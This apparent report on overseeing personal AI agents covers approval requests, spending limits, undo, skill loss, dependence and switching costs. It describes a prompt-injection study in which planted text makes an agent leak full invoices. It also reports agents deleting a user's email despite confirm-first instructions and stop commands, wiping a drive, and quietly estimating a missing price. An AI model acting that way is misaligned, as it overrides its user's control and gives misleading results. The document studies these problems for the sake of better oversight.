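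In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether clearer approval requests help. In their main example, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices, but planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoices into the report. When the agent asks to send the report, the recipient is correct and the file looks ordinary, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

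Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about whether to approve an agent's action, and half of the actions were unsafe. They approved 55% of the unsafe actions when shown an ordinary request. This fell to 43% when the request showed the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. It fell to 24% when the request used the same information to explain the consequence, such as that an attachment contained data from the full invoices. The difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance, so the evidence is stronger for giving people more information than for any particular way of presenting it.

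People took longer to read the better request (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16) and approved fewer legitimate actions (86% instead of 92%). The table shows how these effects add up in an invented example where an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them unsafe, and users behave as they did in the experiment. In the last row, software selects the 100 actions it rates riskiest and catches four of the five unsafe ones.

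| When the agent asks | Time spent on requests | Unsafe actions that go ahead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every action, ordinary request | 4.5 hours | 2.8 |
| Every action, consequence explained | 9.2 hours | 1.2 |
| Riskiest 100 actions, consequence explained | 55 minutes | 2.0 |

Requesting approval for only a tenth of the actions is safer here than sending an ordinary request for all of them, and takes about a fifth of the time. But the safety advantage depends on how well the software selects which actions to ask about. If it caught only three of the five unsafe actions, an average of 2.7 would go ahead, and the advantage would almost disappear. People who rarely see an unsafe request may also become less alert than volunteers for whom half the requests were unsafe.

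Requiring approval according to an action's risk reduces interruptions. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says its automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer misses. Choosing the right actions to refer to users is also not enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every unrequested action to the user, but users approved 46% of them.

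### Limits on money and time

Limits on what an agent may do can protect people who have stopped reading its requests for approval. Muse's permissions can be limited to a single task, service, transaction or period of time. None of the user studies described here tested spending or time limits, so the argument for them is based on how they work.

The effect of a spending limit depends heavily on its amount. On Yan's simulated day, a $10 limit would have stopped both the lounge pass and a $12 insurance policy, while a $50 limit would have stopped neither. A limit on each purchase also needs a limit on the total, since an agent could otherwise make many purchases that each fall under the limit.

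Time limits can keep a permission from lasting longer than it's needed. The traveller's permission to buy a replacement ticket, for example, could expire when they arrive in Boston. But ending access doesn't erase what a system has already copied. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

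Software outside the model also has to enforce the limit. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had instructed an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email anyway. Stop commands from her phone had no effect, and the agent had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

### Review afterwards and undo

Most agents work through a task and then let the user inspect the result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). This takes less attention than approving every step, but people can easily miss mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 people. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a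 wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, so a reasonable-looking series of steps can make a wrong answer more convincing.

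Reviewing an agent's actions afterward is too late for those the user can't undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions in its wider data were irreversible. An agent that asked the user about only those would send eight requests per thousand actions. But nearly half of that data came from software work, and a personal agent that sends messages and makes purchases may take irreversible actions more often.

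A way to undo actions also has to be in place before anything goes wrong. Google's programming agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. In another case from Wang and colleagues, an agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place. No experiment described here measures how much harm undo prevents. The practitioners' study suggests that approval requests should show whether the user can reverse an action. This would help people decide which requests deserve attention.

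### Whether a narrow assistant is easier to supervise

No study has compared how well people supervise a general-purpose agent and a set of narrow assistants doing the same work. Narrow assistants may be easier to supervise. A calendar assistant can take only a few kinds of action, so its user can learn what a normal request looks like. A general agent may combine an email, a file and a payment in one task, so the user has to remember more to judge the final step.

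Hossain and colleagues offer some indirect support. Even when the consequence was explained, people approved 28% of unsafe actions that they could recognise only from earlier steps, compared with 18% of visibly unsafe ones. The samples were small and the scenarios differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several services.

A narrower assistant would not have prevented the aquarium mistake, because one missing price was enough to cause it. Someone with six assistants may also have to deal with six styles of approval request. A fair test would randomly assign people either one general agent or several narrow assistants, then give both groups the same tasks with the same planted errors. It would measure how many errors people caught and how long they took, including time spent moving information between assistants.

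## Whether users come to depend on one agent

People who have delegated a task to an agent for years may lose the knowledge they need to check its work. They may also stay with an agent they no longer like because switching is too much trouble, or miss a deadline because the agent is out of service. All three are forms of dependence, but a person can have one without the others. For example, someone who could easily book a flight unaided may still dread connecting a dozen accounts to a new agent.

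### What programmers learned with and without AI

In the clearest experiment on skill, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers learned Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. People who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone.

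The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average. Everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not. Screen recordings showed large differences in how people used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
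| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the stronger learners may simply have asked better questions. The assistant was also a chatbot rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss because the user doesn't have to work out what to ask.

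Larger experiments have had mixed results. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. A chatbot that gave answers raised their scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% with no detectable loss in exam scores. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant improved later unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access. Fan concludes that no study yet shows whether AI is eroding skills across a population.

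### Whether it matters for errands

These experiments tested people who were learning something new. Most adults already know how to book a flight, and if they forget, they can relearn it quickly. Suppose an agent saves someone twenty minutes a month on booking, and relearning would take an hour. If they use the agent for more than three months, they save time overall, even if they later have to relearn everything.

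The results apply better to people who never learned to do these tasks themselves. A nineteen-year-old whose agent has always compared insurance policies and disputed bills is in much the same position as a programmer who had the assistant write all the code. The hints in Bastani's trial suggest a remedy. The agent could show two or three policies and explain how they differ before the user picks one. This takes longer, so it makes more sense for choosing insurance than for buying a kettle.

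Experienced adults may lose knowledge of their own affairs. A person who pays the electricity bill each month has a rough idea of what it should be. If an agent pays it for two years, they may not notice that the price has risen by a third, or remember which company supplies them. None of these experiments measured that kind of loss.

Wang and colleagues list dependence among agent failures. One example is a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months and held the wheel for only 25 seconds of a fatal 37-minute trip. The case looks more like lapsed attention than lost skill, and few errands an agent runs require the user to take over within seconds.

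### Research that follows people over time

Muse has been available for about three months and Dots for a little over two, so there is no data on long-term use of either. For now, the available evidence has to come from research on chatbots and voice assistants.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot over repeated sessions came to see it as more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and told it more about themselves. The study can't show that closeness caused the disclosure. Whatever the cause, each disclosure to a personal agent can improve the service and add to what the user would have to move when leaving.

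Young adults interviewed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated dependence on chatbots with habitual use, declining ability and a loss of confidence. Some felt distress when a chatbot was unavailable. These are their own impressions, and the study did not test whether their abilities had declined.

For the longest record, researchers spent eighteen months collecting the daily commands that fifteen older adults gave a voice assistant at home. *Voice Agents* (2026) cites it as proof that observation this long is possible. However, the researchers were trying to detect changes in the participants' thinking, so the record doesn't show whether they came to rely on the assistant. A study of dependence would need to ask people to do a few errands without their agent at the start, after six months and after twelve months, and compare them with similar people who had no agent.

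### What a user has to move

The switching cost is the money, time, data or convenience a user loses by changing provider. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) expect companies to compete by accumulating context about users and their projects. Users have more to move when they change agents than when they change chatbots, because an agent also has logins, permissions and standing tasks, such as a summary every Monday.

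| What the user has built up | How it moves now |
|---|---|
| Past conversations | Download a file; some companies can import it |
| Memory | Copy text from the old agent into the new one |
| Logins | Sign in to each service again |
| Permissions | Set them again |
| Standing tasks | Describe them again |

Claude has had a memory import feature since March 2026. Willison (2026) points out that it is just a prompt, which the user pastes into the old chatbot to ask for everything it remembers. The user then pastes the answer into Claude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. This limit is a problem for people who use their agent mainly to plan dinners and holidays. Users can also export Claude's memory by asking for it word for word.

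The method works only as well as the old chatbot's answer. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and that its memory summary leaves some of this out. A user who copies the summary therefore gets only part of what shaped ChatGPT's answers.

Google also accepts a pasted list, along with chat history files of up to 5 gigabytes each. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting the import tool on 19 November. But Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says the tool is unavailable to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also warns that Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models.

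Meta can also import chat files, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). These files may include conversations about a health scare, a job search or a family quarrel, and importing them puts those conversations under the new company's terms. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a free tool that flags sensitive conversations on the user's computer so the user can remove them before importing the file. It currently requires installing Python, a programming language, which will put off most people.

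Anthropic's and Google's instructions don't cover logins, permissions or standing tasks. Companies have a good reason not to transfer permissions automatically, because an "always allow" given for one urgent booking would then also apply at a new company. Logins are easier to move if the user keeps them in an independent password manager, as Dots users can with 1Password. A standing task is mostly a sentence or two of instructions and a schedule, so companies could let users export it fairly easily.

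The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), an organisation that works with technology companies on moving personal data, has designed a common format for chat histories. An agent's data is harder to move. DTI's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) says it may be in the memory, in files or in other software around the model, and calls progress so far "inconsistent and very incomplete". OpenClaw's users can move their data more easily because the agent's memories are text files on their own computers.

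### What EU law requires

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to download personal data they have provided and, where technically feasible, to have one company send it directly to another. Companies widely offer downloads, but DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) finds that direct transfers remain rare. The wording of Article 20 also leaves open to dispute whether the right covers conclusions an agent drew itself, such as that its user dislikes early flights.

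The Digital Markets Act has stronger rules, but they apply only to services the European Commission has designated. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) listed 23 of these in April, none of them an AI assistant. Europeans can therefore use the act to transfer their Amazon purchase history or Google searches, but not an agent's memories. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that many of those consulted wanted the act to cover AI, but that the Commission chose to focus on enforcing the existing rules.

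The EU's Digital Markets Act may not need new rules to cover agents. It already covers "virtual assistants", which it defines partly as software that provides access to other services. The law firm Hausfeld notes in *Regulating artificial intelligence* that this could include ChatGPT or Claude. An agent that books flights and sends mail seems to fit the definition better than a chatbot that only answers questions. Crofts (2026) reports in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* that by June, AI companies were giving the Commission figures on how many people use their assistants, a possible step towards designation.

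In August the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties, including risk assessments, independent audits and transparency reports. The list doesn't include letting users move their ChatGPT memories to another service.

### Changing agents after a year

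In a hypothetical example with invented figures, someone has used an agent for a year. It has 200 memories, access to 12 services, 15 permission rules and 8 standing tasks. The user copies the memories to a new agent, but 40 don't transfer, and the user discovers each missing memory only when the new agent gets something wrong.

| Job | Time |
|---|---:|
| Copy the memories (10 minutes) and check them (15 seconds each) | 60 min |
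| Reconnect 12 services, 3 minutes each | 36 min |
| Set 15 permission rules, 2 minutes each | 30 min |
| Describe and test 8 standing tasks, 10 minutes each | 80 min |
| Notice and correct 40 missing memories, 4 minutes each | 160 min |
| **Total** | **366 min** |

At the $30 an hour used in earlier examples, moving to a new agent costs $183. If the old agent steered the user into overpaying by $4, as in the kettle example, on four purchases a month, a loyal agent would save $16 a month, and the move would take more than eleven months to pay for itself. A user who knew this might reasonably stay. If every memory transferred intact, moving would cost $103 and pay for itself in about six and a half months.

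The biggest difficulty in the example comes after the move, so a quick import can make switching look easier than it is. The user could reduce the risk by running both agents for a few weeks, but would have to make sure the agents didn't both renew the same insurance or answer the same email.

A user who switches agents also has to revoke the old one's access, or it remains another way into the inbox. Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT stops future access but doesn't delete past conversations that used the app's content. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats either, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

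People sometimes leave chatbots in large numbers. *How I Switched from ChatGPT to Claude Without Losing Data* reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a single day in early 2026, and that Claude's free users had grown by more than 60% since January. These figures are second-hand, and a percentage rise in uninstalls doesn't show what share of users left. Most who left probably had no standing tasks to rebuild, so this is weak evidence that people will leave agents as readily.

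### When the agent stops working

*How I Used Claude's Free Memory Import Tool to Leave ChatGPT* (2026), a blog post from that March, attributes a server outage at Claude to that wave of new users. Claude quickly recovered. The post isn't strong evidence of the cause, but it illustrates the risk that many people moving at once could disrupt the service they are moving to.

A short chatbot outage is mostly a nuisance, because the user notices it and can try again later. An agent that works unprompted may fail without anyone noticing. If it is down when an airline cancels a flight, the traveller hears nothing, which normally means nothing is wrong. The deadline for free rebooking may pass before the traveller checks their email. A warning from a separate system would help, since an agent that is down can't report its own failure.

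An agent can also stop being useful when a service blocks it, even if the agent's own servers still work. When Amazon blocked Muse, people who had been using it there had to use the store themselves or go elsewhere. Exporting Muse's memory of them to another agent might not have helped, because Amazon could have blocked that agent too.

Losing an account could be worse than an outage, since an OpenClaw user whose Google account is restricted may lose access to mail, calendar and model at once. If the agent has its own email address, as in Cue, closing the account could also cut off messages from anyone who writes to that address, such as a clinic or landlord. A user can prepare for an outage or a lost account by keeping a list of standing tasks, deadlines and contact details outside the agent. The list would also make a planned switch to another agent faster.

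### When reliance is reasonable

People rely on accountants, trains and washing machines without seeing this as a weakness. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that nearly complete delegation may be justified for routine, low-risk tasks that can be undone. For decisions about health, learning and other serious matters, it argues that agents should explain more and leave more to the person.

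Some users feel that AI gives them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) draws on close observation of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in early 2025. They often linked long-term use to a greater ability to act for themselves, and this feeling helped to keep them using chatbots. The study also stresses that feeling more capable is different from being more capable. Because it observed only daily users, its sample leaves out people who tried a chatbot and felt no benefit.

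Disabled people may have the most to gain from an agent. Someone whose tremor makes web forms exhausting might ask a sister to order prescriptions and book transport. With an agent, they could do both at any hour, without asking her or telling her about every appointment. They would depend on the agent, but they already depend on their sister, so comparing them with a person who fills in the forms easily and might lose the habit would make little sense.

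This benefit is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The research on daily chatbot users did not look at disabled people separately, and Ding and colleagues offer an argument rather than a trial. An agent can also exclude people. *Voice Agents* notes that accent and language affect who can use a spoken agent reliably. A trial could offer agents to a randomly chosen half of a group of disabled volunteers and count the errands each half completed without another person's help.

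The same person would also suffer most from an outage. Most users can order a prescription themselves if the agent fails, but someone with a severe tremor may not be able to, and the sister may no longer know which pharmacy to call. A phone line answered by a person would help this user more than practice at filling in forms.

### One agent or several assistants

Someone with six narrow assistants can replace the calendar assistant in an afternoon and leave the rest alone. Someone who changes general agents has to set up everything again at about the same time. But the six may take longer to set up in total, and some can't be replaced. A shop's assistant comes with the shop, so a customer who dislikes it has to ignore it or buy elsewhere.

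If a user relies on one general agent, a single outage can stop all of their tasks. Dividing the tasks among narrow assistants limits an outage at one of them to one kind of task. This protection is weaker if the assistants run on the same company's model, because they may then fail together. The user may not know which model each assistant uses.

Copying details from one narrow assistant to another is tedious, but it keeps the user familiar with what they have booked and what they pay. A general agent could preserve some of that familiarity by sending a short monthly list of renewals, price changes and new commitments, if the user reads it.
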